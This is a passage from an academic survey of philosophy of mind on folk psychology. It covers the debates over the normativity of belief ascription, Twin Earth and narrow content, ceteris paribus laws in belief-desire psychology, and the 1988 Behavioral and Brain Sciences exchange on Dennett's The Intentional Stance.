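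The rule also has difficulty with the card problem. If you see at once that the answer is E and 7, and you project yourself onto the next participant, you will predict the correct answer and will usually be wrong. You could correct for this by remembering that most people get it wrong, but then you are relying on something you have learned about people. Dennett likewise granted that his own method uses learned generalizations about how people go wrong, but he insisted that they are laid over a framework of rational norms. Both men therefore need these generalizations, but they disagree about the framework to which they are added.

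Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, rejected projection altogether. A three-year-old hears his father talking about a philosophical distinction and correctly thinks that his father has beliefs about it that the child couldn't express. If ascribing a belief means comparing it with one that would make the child say the same thing, the child's thought contradicts itself. Stich can answer that, on his view, a belief is first of all a state with a certain sort of causal role, so the child can suppose that his father has such states without being able to say which. But Fodor and Lepore were surely right that what a person can believe doesn't depend on what an observer can say.

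### Is ascription normative in itself?

Fodor and Lepore mainly attacked the claim that ascribing beliefs and desires involves norms of rationality. They took Dennett to be arguing that because we have to treat imperfect creatures as rational, what we ascribe to them is partly our own interpretation and not plain fact. They replied that we often predict what people will do without assuming that they are rational. A chess player who always falls for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, will probably fall for the next one. A reader expects tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy reliably does what he intends, and may never have wondered whether delivering papers is rational for him. Sailors likewise predict the wind without knowing what causes it.

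They also denied that prediction needs anything like perfect rationality. In their invented example, people who believe p and "if p then q" go on to believe q 87 percent of the time. That would be enough to make ascriptions useful, and it would be a fact about people, not something the interpreter contributed.

Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that nobody could collect such a figure in the way they supposed. He imagined a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire on which 13 percent of the people who tick "true" for p and for "if p then q" tick "false" for q. We would ask whether they had understood the sentences, and if they persisted, that would be the best possible evidence that they hadn't. So we can't first establish that someone holds two beliefs and then check whether they draw the conclusion. Fodor might propose looking for the formulas in their belief boxes, but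 to know that we had found the belief box, and not a store of memorized sentences, we would have to see whether its contents guided the person sensibly. Dennett attributed the chess player's weakness to a bias in how the player searches through possible moves, which is a matter for the design stance.

The questionnaire is convincing for very short steps. If someone said that five is greater than three and that three is not less than five, we would doubt that they understood the words. It is much less convincing for Linda, since a student who gets the Linda problem wrong may understand "bank teller" as well as anyone. Dennett's argument therefore supports only a requirement that believers draw enough of the obvious conclusions, with no definite number that counts as enough. Stich has to accept something like this too, because he agreed that we can't make sense of Otto. Fodor and Lepore can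 say that Otto shows only how we find out about beliefs, but they need to explain how we could find out without relying on people being fairly sensible.

Fodor and Lepore also made the more basic objection that what a creature doesn't really have can't help it to survive, so Dennett could not both appeal to evolution and treat beliefs as a matter of interpretation. Dennett answered that by the same reasoning a low centre of gravity could not keep a sailing boat from capsizing. This is a fair reply to the charge that he thought there were no beliefs. But it leaves open whether the norms we use to discover what people believe also help make it true that they believe it, since an engineer can calculate a boat's centre of gravity without assuming that the boat is well designed.

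## Twin Earth, narrow content and what makes two beliefs the same

Fodor and Lepore imagined finding out how often people draw a certain conclusion. To do this, a psychologist must be able to tell when two people believe the same thing. In one sense, two people never share a belief, because one can change her mind while the other does not. A science of belief needs another sense, in which a whole classroom can hold the same belief, and a rule for deciding when people's beliefs count as the same in that sense.

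Two rules for deciding whether beliefs are the same seem obvious, but they conflict. The first is that a true belief and a false belief cannot be the same belief. The second is that two beliefs are the same if they lead people with the same desires and other beliefs to act in the same way. Suppose that Sam and Misha each believe themselves to be ill, and that only Sam is right. Both go to bed and send for a doctor. Their beliefs are different under the first rule and the same under the second. Fodor, who used this example in 1980, recommended keeping both rules, and then based his psychology on the second.

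### Two planets and one patient

The best-known argument for letting truth and reference decide whether two beliefs are the same comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H₂O but a substance with a long formula, which he shortened to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures nobody can tell it from water. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows this chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are alike in appearance, feelings and thoughts, and they use the word "water" in the same way. Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. When we point to a glass and call its contents water, we mean to include whatever is the same liquid as this, and scientists may take a long time to discover what that is. So if Oscar had called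 a flask of XYZ "water", he would have been mistaken, even though nobody at the time could have known it.

Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He was writing about words, but others soon applied the argument to beliefs. Oscar believes that water is wet, whereas his double has never come across water and has a belief about XYZ. The two men could not be exact duplicates, since the human body is mostly water, but some of Putnam's other examples avoid this difficulty. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both, yet his word "elm" referred only to elms, as everyone else's did.

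Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, kept the natural surroundings the same and changed only how other people used a word. A man who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, comes to think that it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else could be wrong. Burge then imagined that the man's body, his sensations and the words he had heard were all the same up to that visit, but that doctors and dictionaries also applied "arthritis" to various rheumatic complaints outside the joints. What the man told the doctor could then have been true. Burge held that in this second case the man would have no beliefs about arthritis, because neither he nor anyone around him would have used the word to mean arthritis.

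The philosopher Gabriel Segal found it odd to say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, he suggested that the man has a wider concept of his own and attaches the wrong word to it. But the man gave up his opinion about his thigh after hearing from the doctor, which counts against this suggestion, because if he had only picked the wrong word, he could have kept the opinion and reworded it. Segal's point about concepts such as phlogiston is stronger, since people reasoned with that concept although nothing in their surroundings could have supplied its content.

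### Methodological solipsism

Putnam called a psychological state *narrow* if being in it does not presuppose that anything exists besides the person in it, and *wide* if it does. Jealousy is wide, because a man can be jealous of his neighbour only if he has a neighbour. Putnam called the assumption that all genuine psychological states are narrow *methodological solipsism*, and he rejected it. He thought three centuries of failure in mentalistic psychology were strong evidence against it. Fodor replied, "I should have such failures," since he took them to include everybody from Locke and Kant to Freud and Chomsky.

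Fodor adopted the policy in the 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted. He held that mental processes respond only to the form of a thought, so its truth makes no difference to them. He illustrated this with a program by Terry Winograd that discussed an arrangement of blocks in something like English and took requests to move them. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if they did. All the machine's "beliefs" were therefore false, yet it worked as well as it would have if they were true.

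Fodor also thought that we explain what people do in this way. Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, we can expect him to call on his neighbours. But he may believe that she is in Latvia. It is still true of the girl next door that he wants to meet her, though we can predict almost nothing from that. His behaviour depends on how he represents her, and Fodor hoped that such differences in representation would always correspond to differences in form.

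He also argued that a psychology of wide states would have to wait for the rest of science, because its laws would need to describe the things people think about in the terms that other sciences use in their laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" picks out salt, but no scientific law uses that description, and "NaCl" became available only after chemists had done their work. This requirement is too strict, since a zoologist can study how bees find nectar without a complete chemical analysis of it. Burge argued in 1986 that psychologists already relied on facts about people's surroundings, and cited David Marr's theory of vision, though Segal and Egan disputed his reading of Marr.

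### Stich draws the opposite moral

Two years before Fodor's paper, Stich began from much the same idea in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978). His *principle of autonomy* allows psychologists to explain behaviour only by properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica. This rules out knowledge, for example, because a person can know only what is true. If Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, his belief explains the answer, and he would have written the same if his source had only been guessing, so that he did not know it.

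Stich took the principle to be obvious, and reported that every psychologist he asked agreed with him. In his 1983 book he supported it with what he called the replacement argument. If kidnappers replaced a man with an exact replica, the replica would behave just as the man would have, so a science of behaviour ought to treat the two alike. But whether the two would behave alike depends on how we describe behaviour. The replica could sign a contract to sell the man's house, but he could not sell it, since he does not own it. Fodor reasonably answered this sort of difficulty by letting psychologists choose the descriptions that suit their laws. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy she is also insulting her future husband, but a psychologist needs to explain only the rudeness.

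Stich argued that beliefs fail the test for the same reason that knowledge does. He believed, correctly, that he had tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, a sweet white wine. A replica made a minute ago would believe the same of himself and be wrong. If Stich were frozen, shipped to Iceland and thawed a century or two later, he would still believe that it was the twentieth century and that there were strawberry farms nearby. He added two cases in Putnam's style. In one, a man in 1700 and his double on a distant planet have heard that lizards dissolve in water, which is false on Earth but true of the liquid and the lizards on the other planet.

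In each case the two believers are physically alike, yet one belief is true and the other false, so by the first rule they are different beliefs. Psychologists who accept the principle of autonomy therefore cannot explain behaviour by people's beliefs about themselves, about where and when they are, about other people or about kinds of stuff. That leaves very little of everyday psychology. Stich later admitted that intuition does not settle whether the first rule is correct. If Jones and Smith each expect to win the next presidential election, it is equally natural to say that they believe the same thing and that they do not. He instead based the rule on the theory that having a belief means being related to something, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way.

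An obvious response is to split each belief into an inner part, which replicas share, and a relation to the surroundings. Stich granted that some such analysis must be possible. But the inner part would refer to nothing and have no truth value, and he saw no reason to call it a belief. He and Fodor agreed that psychologists should group Oscar with his double, but Stich inferred that psychologists should do without content. This became one of his reasons for the syntactic theory of mind.

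### One state, two planets

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor tried to show that the inner part has a content after all. He proposed that Oscar and his double share a rule that connects each thinker's surroundings with what his belief is about. Similarly, when Sam and Misha say "I am ill", they say different things but follow one rule, that "I" stands for whoever is speaking. The *narrow content* of a belief is a function, in the mathematical sense, from contexts to truth conditions. The belief's ordinary or *wide content* is the truth condition that the function yields for the thinker's actual context.

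Suppose Oscar and his double each look at a glass of clear liquid and have the belief they would express by saying "That is water".

| Context in which the thinker formed his idea of water | Wide content of the belief | If the glass holds H₂O | If the glass holds XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | The glass holds H₂O | true | false |
| Twin Earth | The glass holds XYZ | false | true |

If we call the function *f*, then *f*(Earth) is the condition that the glass holds H₂O, and *f*(Twin Earth) is the condition that it holds XYZ. The two men differ in wide content because they are in different contexts. They have the same narrow content because *f* is the same for both, whatever other contexts we add to the table. The context includes the thinker's past, so if someone flew Oscar to Twin Earth and gave him a glass of XYZ, he would still be thinking about H₂O, at least at first, and his belief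 that the glass holds water would be false.

Fodor's main argument for narrow content was that scientists classify things by their causal powers, and that internal duplicates have the same causal powers. An astronaut on the Moon may lift a weight that a person on Earth cannot, but that does not make the astronaut stronger. To compare their strength, we have to put them in the same place. Likewise, if Oscar and his double stood in the same kitchen, they would get the same liquid from the tap. Burge answered that scientists often judge causal powers against a thing's normal surroundings. An organ whose function is to pump waste is not a heart, even if a surgeon could put it in a heart's place. Fodor accepted that other sciences classify some things by their relations, such as planets. Baker, a defender of the everyday notion of belief, argued that Fodor's argument either fails to exclude wide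 content or excludes every other relation as well.

### What do Oscar and his double both believe?

English has no good way to state the narrow content that Oscar and his double share. "That water is wet" misdescribes the double's belief, "that XYZ is wet" misdescribes Oscar's, and other words for the stuff would have wide contents too. Fodor conceded that narrow content seems "radically inexpressible". He thought we can only "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence such as "Water is wet" and leaving the context open.

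In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich solved this problem on Fodor's behalf with a notation. The bracketed ascription "believes that [water is wet]" applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their physical duplicates. Anyone who can use an ordinary ascription can use the bracketed one. It groups together very different people, though. An expert chemist and Oscar, who knows nothing of molecules, both believe that water is wet, but only the chemist would think of testing a suspicious liquid before calling it water.

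In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France believing what he would express as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London, learns English from the people around him, and comes to believe that London is not pretty, without realizing that this is the city he used to call Londres. Judged by their wide contents, his beliefs contradict each other, but he is not irrational, since no amount of thought would show him the mistake. Many philosophers wanted narrow content partly to describe people like him. Using the brackets brings the contradiction back, because Pierre would then believe both that [London is pretty] and that [London is not pretty].

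Kenneth Taylor pointed out that Fodor's official definition does better than the brackets. Two beliefs might have the same truth condition in the actual context but different ones in another, so the functions differ. Stich replied that he was not clear what a context is. This seems fair, since applying the definition requires us to decide which facts about Pierre to keep fixed when we imagine him in another world. Narrow content alone also doesn't determine what would make a belief true, which was Stich's complaint in 1978. Fodor called his theory a "'no content' account of narrow content" and said he was prepared to "give Stich everything except what he wants".

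By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor had abandoned the idea that psychology needs narrow content. As Aydede explains, he was now asking how psychological laws could mention content if thinking is computation, and he had settled on a theory in which meaning consists only of what words stand for. He argued that psychologists could ignore Twin Earth because the laws of nature do not allow XYZ to exist. McCarthy, in *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1990), likewise found it comforting, as an engineer, that chemistry seems to rule out such a substance. People like Pierre and Oedipus do exist, but Fodor treated their cases as accidents, which a law can tolerate if it holds only other things being equal.

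That solution is simpler than narrow content, but it depends on confusions like Pierre's being rare. Brook, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, objects that narrow content should not be dismissed so easily, because the contents of our thoughts seem to stay the same when our causal surroundings change. Burge had already questioned that impression. If Oscar lived on Twin Earth for long enough, his thoughts would plausibly come to be about XYZ without his noticing.

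### Tom and the two pizza parlours

Dennett wanted to describe what Oscar and his double share without assuming that they have sentences in their heads. In "Beyond Belief" (1982), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, he proposed that a theorist study how a creature is built and ask what sort of world would suit it best. He called this the creature's *notional world*, a kind of fictional world that the theorist devises to describe the creature's outlook. A child's notional world may contain Santa Claus. Oscar and his double have the same notional world, with a drinkable liquid in its lakes, even though the real liquids differ.

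The method works for dogs as well as people, and the theorist need not work out wide contents first. But it is hard to say what "suits it best" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that a homicidal maniac is after him. He would do better in a world without the maniac, but the maniac belongs in his notional world. We could instead ask which world he is best prepared to cope with, but a course in martial arts might prepare him for dangers he does not believe in.

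Dennett used a story he called the Ballad of Shakey's Pizza Parlor to test ordinary talk of what beliefs are about. Tom carves his initials on the wall of the men's room in a Shakey's in Costa Mesa, California. His friends drug him and carry him to another Shakey's, in Westwood, where he wakes up unaware of the move. He believes that he has carved his initials in the men's room. We could call this a true belief about the room in Costa Mesa or a false one about the room in Westwood. Tom's notional world contains only one such room, and we cannot tell from a description of that world which real room to match it with.

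McCarthy thought the question had no answer because "belief about" is a concept of limited use. He compared it to a flip-flop, an electronic component that stores a single bit. Its maker specifies what it will do only when the voltages stay within certain limits and the inputs change at the right times. Outside those conditions, two flip-flops of the same make may behave differently without either being faulty. Tom's friends have broken the "design rules" for saying what a belief is about, and our ideas may or may not extend naturally to his case. McCarthy did not think this really contradicted Dennett's view.

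He thought it more useful to ask how to build a robot that could recover from Tom's situation. Tom needs to learn only that his friends moved him, and he promptly reorients himself. So a designer should give the robot a language in which it would have to revise as few stored sentences as possible. This is a sensible way to treat Tom, but it helps less with Pierre. Nobody drugged him, and people quite often know one thing under two names. If the rules for "belief about" exclude all such people, we cannot apply them to a good deal of everyday life.

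Dennett also doubted that there is always a fact about what a word covers before its users need to decide. He imagined people who use the word "glug" for the gas in their swamps, which is methane, the only gas there that burns. If they met acetylene and called that glug too, he thought nothing would settle whether they had made a mistake. Putnam would say that scientists could find out, as they did with water, but his argument works only for words whose users meant to pick out a single chemical kind, and the users of "glug" may never have meant to.

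### Narrow content since 2018

Burge and Robert Stalnaker continued to reject narrow content, while Segal held that ordinary content is already narrow. David Chalmers developed a version that does have truth conditions. He takes a belief's narrow content to be the set of ways the world might turn out to be that would make the belief true. If the liquid in our lakes turns out to be XYZ, then water is XYZ, and Oscar's belief that the lakes contain water is still true. To apply Chalmers's account, we have to describe the possibilities in words that do not have wide content, and critics doubt that there are enough such words.

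Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made the most sustained attack on narrow content in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). They require that a belief's content, together with the circumstances in which someone has it, always determine whether the belief is true. Suppose a man in room 250 and his duplicate in room 251 both think "I am in room 250". Their beliefs have the same narrow content but only the first man's is true, so the circumstances must include who is thinking. Other examples show that they must also include the time. The book then describes Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half has a thought that he would express as "Kit is human", but in one half "Kit" refers to a person on his left and in the other to a wax model on his right. He has these indistinguishable thoughts at the same moment, and only one is true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that we can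 deal with all such cases only by making truth relative to the particular thought, or by something equally unattractive.

Anandi Hattiangadi replied that Mirror Man is really two thinkers, and Chalmers replied that mirror images are not exact duplicates, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that neither reply answers. Chalmers also suggested a weaker view, on which content depends only on what is inside the thinker but duplicates need not share all their content. This gives up the idea that Oscar and his double must have the same narrow content, which was the reason for introducing the notion.

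Ethan Jerzak proposed in 2021 that if beliefs are not separate items, narrow content may belong to a person's whole outlook. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded in the same year that some of their objections to such content were not decisive, and that the Mirror Man case would not threaten one version of it. Narrow content of this sort is close to Dennett's notional world. A psychologist could use it to say what Oscar and his double have in common, but would need some other way to say which of Oscar's beliefs made him reach for the glass.

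## Whether belief-desire psychology can be a science with laws

Fodor could dismiss people like Pierre and Oedipus as accidents because he thought the laws of psychology hold only "other things being equal". Philosophers call such a law a *ceteris paribus law*, after the Latin for that phrase. His realism also required the everyday generalizations about belief and desire to be largely true, and the usual example of one is this:

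If someone wants q and believes that doing a will bring q about, then, other things being equal, she does a.

The generalization that people do what they believe will get them what they want is false without a "ceteris paribus" clause. A woman who wants to stay dry, and believes that taking her umbrella will keep her dry, may still leave it behind because she wants even more to have both hands free, prefers to take a taxi, or thinks the umbrella is locked in the office. *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward, 1985) adds the conditions that no other desire overrides this one, that she believes the action is within her power, and that she doesn't believe some other action would be a better way to get what she wants. The "ceteris paribus" clause is still needed, because she could meet all these conditions and then forget the umbrella when the telephone rings, or have a stroke.

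### False or empty

It would be hard to replace the hedge with a list of everything that could interfere, because the list would have no obvious end and would include many things, such as strokes and falling roof tiles, that have nothing to do with what the woman believes or wants. But if psychologists leave the hedge open, they can always attribute a failure to act as expected to some interference, and the law then seems to mean only that the woman does a unless she doesn't. The philosopher of science Marc Lange compared empty hedges of this sort to those of a runner who boasts of a four-minute mile and adds a new condition after each failure, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", so that we soon realize she isn't claiming anything.

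Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that geologists face the same problem. A meandering river erodes its outer bank because the current runs fastest round the outside of a bend. As a strict law this is false, since the river may freeze or dry up, or somebody may line the bank with concrete. If geologists add "other things being equal", a philosopher could object that they have said only that a river erodes its outer bank unless it doesn't. But geologists clearly know something about rivers, since they can predict which bank will crumble and say which one would have crumbled if the river had curved the other way. Fodor conceded that it was "a long story" how such generalizations "manage to be both hedged and informative" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, 2011). He thought that a philosopher who accepts geology without that story has no reason to reject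 psychology for lacking it.

### How a law can have exceptions

Fodor (1974) had already argued in *Special Sciences* that the special sciences, meaning all the sciences other than basic physics, group together events that have nothing interesting in common physically. One of his examples is Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. No law of physics is about all of these and nothing else. Fodor thought beliefs and desires were probably similar, with brains realizing the same psychological state in many different ways.

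This explains how a psychological law can have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none. Suppose that whenever the woman wants to stay dry and believes her umbrella will keep her dry, that combination of desire and belief is one of three physical states, P1, P2 or P3. Physical laws lead from P1 and P2 to different movements, both of which count as taking the umbrella. From P3, in which a clot is about to block an artery, they lead to her collapse. Whenever she is in P3 she is an exception to the psychological law, and a neurologist can explain why. Psychologists could remove the exception by counting P3 as a different psychological state. But if they did this for every physical difference, they would have a separate law for each physical state and no law covering everyone who wants to stay dry. Fodor preferred to keep the general law and accept the exceptions.

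The comparison with geology shows that a hedged law can still be good science, but two differences between the fields weaken it. Geologists know how moving water wears away a bank, so they have a good idea of what would stop it. Nobody knew in comparable detail how a belief and a desire produce an action. Geologists can also see that a river meanders without checking whether it erodes anything, whereas we judge what people believe and want largely by what they do. If the woman kept leaving her umbrella at home in the rain, and we could find nothing that interfered, we would begin to doubt that she minded getting wet.

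### Davidson's case against strict laws

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson distinguished two kinds of rough generalization. We can make a *homonomic* one more exact by adding conditions in the same vocabulary, as physicists do. A *heteronomic* one gives us reason to think that an exact law is at work, but we can state that law only in a different vocabulary. Davidson thought that most practical knowledge, and most of science, was heteronomic. He argued that the mind is not a closed system, since many things that affect it, such as a blood clot, are not mental, so psychologists cannot make their generalizations exact by adding further facts about beliefs and desires. Fodor could agree, since generalizations about rivers and concrete cannot be made exact in their own vocabulary either.

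Davidson also argued that no strict law could connect mental states with physical ones. He compared ascribing beliefs to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we might suspect the test or doubt that the rods were rigid, because without this principle we could hardly make sense of length. He thought the principle of charity plays the same part for beliefs, whereas physicists do not have to describe anything as reasonable. Suppose one type of brain state had always accompanied the belief that it will rain. If we then met a man in that state who was hanging out his washing and betting on sunshine, we would look at everything else he said and did before deciding what he believed, and the brain scan would not settle the matter. Davidson concluded that such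 a correlation could be useful but never a strict law.

Davidson still held that beliefs can be causes. If somebody sank the *Bismarck*, he argued, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink it. He assumed that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both. Since no strict law covers mental events described as mental, a decision that helped to sink a ship must also have a physical description, and so be a physical event. Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that this reasoning was unusual. Most earlier philosophers who identified mental events with physical ones had thought they needed to discover laws connecting the two, while Davidson's argument depends on there being none.

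Davidson's argument does not refute Fodor's main claim, because Fodor never said that the laws of psychology were strict. They disagreed about the status of hedged generalizations. Davidson took a hedged generalization as a sign that there is an exact law elsewhere. Fodor held in 1991, in a passage that Fenton-Glynn quotes, that hedged and strict laws are two kinds of natural necessity and differ only in that hedged laws can have exceptions.

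### What would make a hedged law true?

Schiffer challenged that claim in the journal *Mind* in 1991, and Fodor answered him in the same issue using the idea of a *completer*. Suppose a state A can take several physical forms, and the law is that A leads to B, other things being equal. A condition C completes one of these forms if the form and C together guarantee B, but neither does so alone. For P1, the completer might be that the umbrella is within reach, nothing distracts the woman, her nerves and muscles work, and other conditions hold that a neurologist or physicist would have to spell out.

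The simplest proposal is that the hedged law is true if every physical form of A has a completer. Schiffer objected that psychological states are very unlikely to meet this condition, because some forms of a desire will probably have no completer for a given law. Fodor accepted this but replied that the law can still be true if any form without a completer for it has completers for many other laws about A.

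This turned out to be too permissive. Peter Mott pointed out in 1992 that it would count "thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal" as a law. Perhaps no physical form of thirst has a completer for eating salt, but each has completers for plenty of other laws about thirst, so each qualifies for the escape route. Arnold Silverberg suggested also requiring that sufficiently many forms of thirst have completers for the law about salt. This deals with the example, but in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999), Earman and Roberts shared Silverberg's own worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "ceteris paribus". They thought we could make it precise only with at least a sketch of how psychology reduces to neuroscience.

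In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey took another approach, comparing the hedge to a cheque. Someone who asserts a hedged law promises that, for every exception, some independent factor explains it. "Independent" means roughly that the factor must explain something besides the exception. If the woman leaves her umbrella behind because of a stroke, the stroke also explains her slurred speech, so the promise is kept. If a psychologist posits an "umbrella-blocking force" and the only evidence for it is the missing umbrella, the promise is broken. On this account, nobody has to list the possible exceptions in advance, and the law is not empty, because an exception with no independent explanation would count against it.

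Earman and Roberts found a counterexample. Take the supposed law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other properties, such as how it responds to heat. Every other ball that fails to conduct has a similar explanation. The supposed law therefore passes the test, though being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz showed that this problem is very widespread. By the same standard, it would be a law that, other things being equal, anyone who looks to the right sees a kangaroo.

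Pietroski and Rey's test requires explanations for a law's failures, but it doesn't require the law's first condition to make any difference to the second. Psychologists can often check for that directly. They could truthfully tell a random half of a group of commuters that rain is on the way, then count umbrellas in both halves. If the commuters who heard the forecast carry many more umbrellas, the forecast made a difference, even if nobody can say why some of them left theirs at home. A similar experiment with balls and cubes of the same materials would show that shape doesn't matter.

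It is less clear that the experiment would establish a law. Earman and Roberts thought that the special sciences do not need laws. Sociologists can find that two things go together in a particular population when certain other factors are held constant, and this can help explain particular events. They saw a "ceteris paribus law" as an early version of a theory, which scientists state in the hope of finding something more definite. They also rejected Fodor's 1991 suggestion that even physics might have no strict laws. An astronomer who predicts a planet's orbit may have to assume that only gravity acts on it, but that is an assumption about the planet. Newton's second law concerns the total force on a body, whatever its source, and needs no "ceteris paribus" clause.

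If the generalizations of belief-desire psychology are too vague to be true or false, they cannot be "largely true", as Fodor required. He could still claim that people usually do what they think will get them what they want. That is surely right, but it is not obviously a law, and Dennett would accept it too.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. Reviewing the exchange between Schiffer and Fodor more than ten years later, Fischer found that attempts to resolve it had failed and that both positions were still persuasive. In 2002 Earman, Roberts and Smith wrote that scientists who use the phrase "ceteris paribus" are only pointing to "more respectable claims". Others have tried to say what the phrase means. Wolfgang Spohn takes it to mean "under normal conditions", and Lange allows a science to ignore exceptions that fall outside its purposes, such as the effect of a comet on the price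 of wheat. In *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (2012), Strevens traces the exceptions to the mechanism behind a regularity. The mechanism works only in certain conditions, and other things can disrupt it. This account would suit Fodor best, since his inner sentences are a proposal about the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry last revised in 2024, suggests that hedged generalizations may work quite differently in physics, biology and economics, and calls for detailed case studies.

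### Twenty-five centuries without progress

Churchland did not object to hedged laws. His 1981 paper includes some of the laws he thought people use, such as one on which a person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q, "barring confusion, distraction, etc." But he thought these laws belonged to a poor theory, which leaves mental illness, creative imagination, sleep, learning and memory largely or wholly mysterious and cannot explain how somebody catches a ball on the run. The theory had also stagnated for at least twenty-five centuries, and he thought we were hardly better than Sophocles at explaining what people do. He saw no prospect of reducing it to neuroscience, and he took this, together with its other failings, as a reason to think it false.

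Horgan and Woodward answered each charge. They thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a theory ought to explain. Critics once expected theories of light to account for facts that we now assign to the physiology and psychology of vision, and this held back the study of optics. A theory of why people act as they do may likewise leave sleep unexplained. This answer works well for sleep and for catching a ball, but less well for mental illness, because a person with delusions has strange beliefs, and we might expect a theory of belief to help explain them. Horgan and Woodward also replied that psychologists had developed detailed theories of learning, memory and perception using concepts much like belief and desire. If these theories succeed, the everyday concepts were a useful starting point, though some everyday generalizations may have to be abandoned.

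They also doubted that folk psychology had stayed the same. Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seem to have explained behaviour more often by lasting character traits, while people now appeal more to circumstances and unconscious motives. In any case, lack of change is poor evidence of error. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot, or that a camel died for lack of water, and they were often right. Most people who use folk psychology want to understand a particular person, not to discover new laws.

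On reduction, Horgan and Woodward appealed to Davidson's view that each particular belief is some event in the brain. If so, beliefs can exist and cause actions even though no law matches kinds of belief with kinds of brain event. Fodor's point about money supports them, since physicists have no word for monetary exchanges, yet nobody concludes that there are none. Folk psychology could still be false, but Churchland could not infer this just from its failure to reduce to neuroscience.

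### A craft without laws

Dennett suggested a different reply, denying that folk psychology is primarily a theory. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* he described it as a craft that people learn much as they learn the grammar of their native language. In 1991 he distinguished the craft from its "ideology", what people say about how it works. The ideology could be wrong, for example in treating beliefs as inner causes of a certain kind, while the craft still gave good predictions.

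On this view, a neighbour who takes the intentional stance works out what it would be sensible for the woman to do and predicts that she will take her umbrella. He does not need to deduce this from a law about people who want to stay dry. He learns from experience when people are likely to be careless, and this need not depend on exceptionless rules. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, similarly contrasts having a body of knowledge with having a skill, such as throwing a curveball, which a person may do well without being able to explain how.

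Stich and Ravenscroft pointed out that folk psychology cannot be false if it is only a skill, but then it cannot be true either, which does not help a realist. Horgan and Woodward objected to Dennett's instrumentalism for a related reason. When we say that a woman took her umbrella *because* she thought it would rain, we seem to claim more than that we could have predicted it, and they thought that only real inner causes could make such explanations true.

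Dennett's comparison with grammar also leaves open whether the craft depends on a theory. Speakers can rarely state the grammatical rules of their language, but many linguists explain their ability to speak it by supposing that they know the rules tacitly. Stich and Ravenscroft report that cognitive scientists usually explain abilities by an internal body of rules or information. If the neighbour has such a body of information about people, some of it may be false, and Churchland could direct his criticism at that. But psychologists would first have to find out what it contains, since the neighbour couldn't tell them.

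## The 1988 exchange on The Intentional Stance in Behavioral and Brain Sciences

Philosophers who agreed that the neighbour predicts well could still disagree about what, if anything, his predictions describe. Many of them had a chance to press Dennett on this in the September 1988 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long article with short commentaries from several fields and the author's response. Dennett's précis of *The Intentional Stance* began on page 495, twenty-four commentaries filled thirty pages, and his response ended on page 546.

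Most of the commentators were philosophers, among them Michael Dummett, Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman. Others studied animals, including Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who worked on the alarm calls of wild monkeys, the zoologist Donald Griffin, known for his research on echolocation in bats, and the psychologist David Premack, who worked with chimpanzees. Allen Newell and Aaron Sloman came from artificial intelligence. The mixture suited the book, since Dennett claimed in the précis that artificial intelligence, cognitive science and evolutionary theory all use the intentional stance. With little more than a page each, most commentators had room for only one complaint. Some kept to a detail, as M. P. Smith did with tacit representation. Several wanted Dennett to say plainly whether there are beliefs, but they disagreed about which answer he should give.

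### What a calculator lacks

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected to Dennett's starting point, which was to look at the mind from the third-person, materialistic perspective of contemporary science. Taylor replied that scientists had designed that perspective to exclude a central feature of minds, which he called "mattering". Things matter to people and animals in a way they don't to a calculator. Someone on a skiing holiday may believe that it is snowing, hope that the ski lift will run, and have toothache or butterflies in the stomach, and Taylor counted all of these as cases of mattering. He thought Dennett, by refusing to be a realist about such states, had explained away the difference between beings that care about things and beings that don't.

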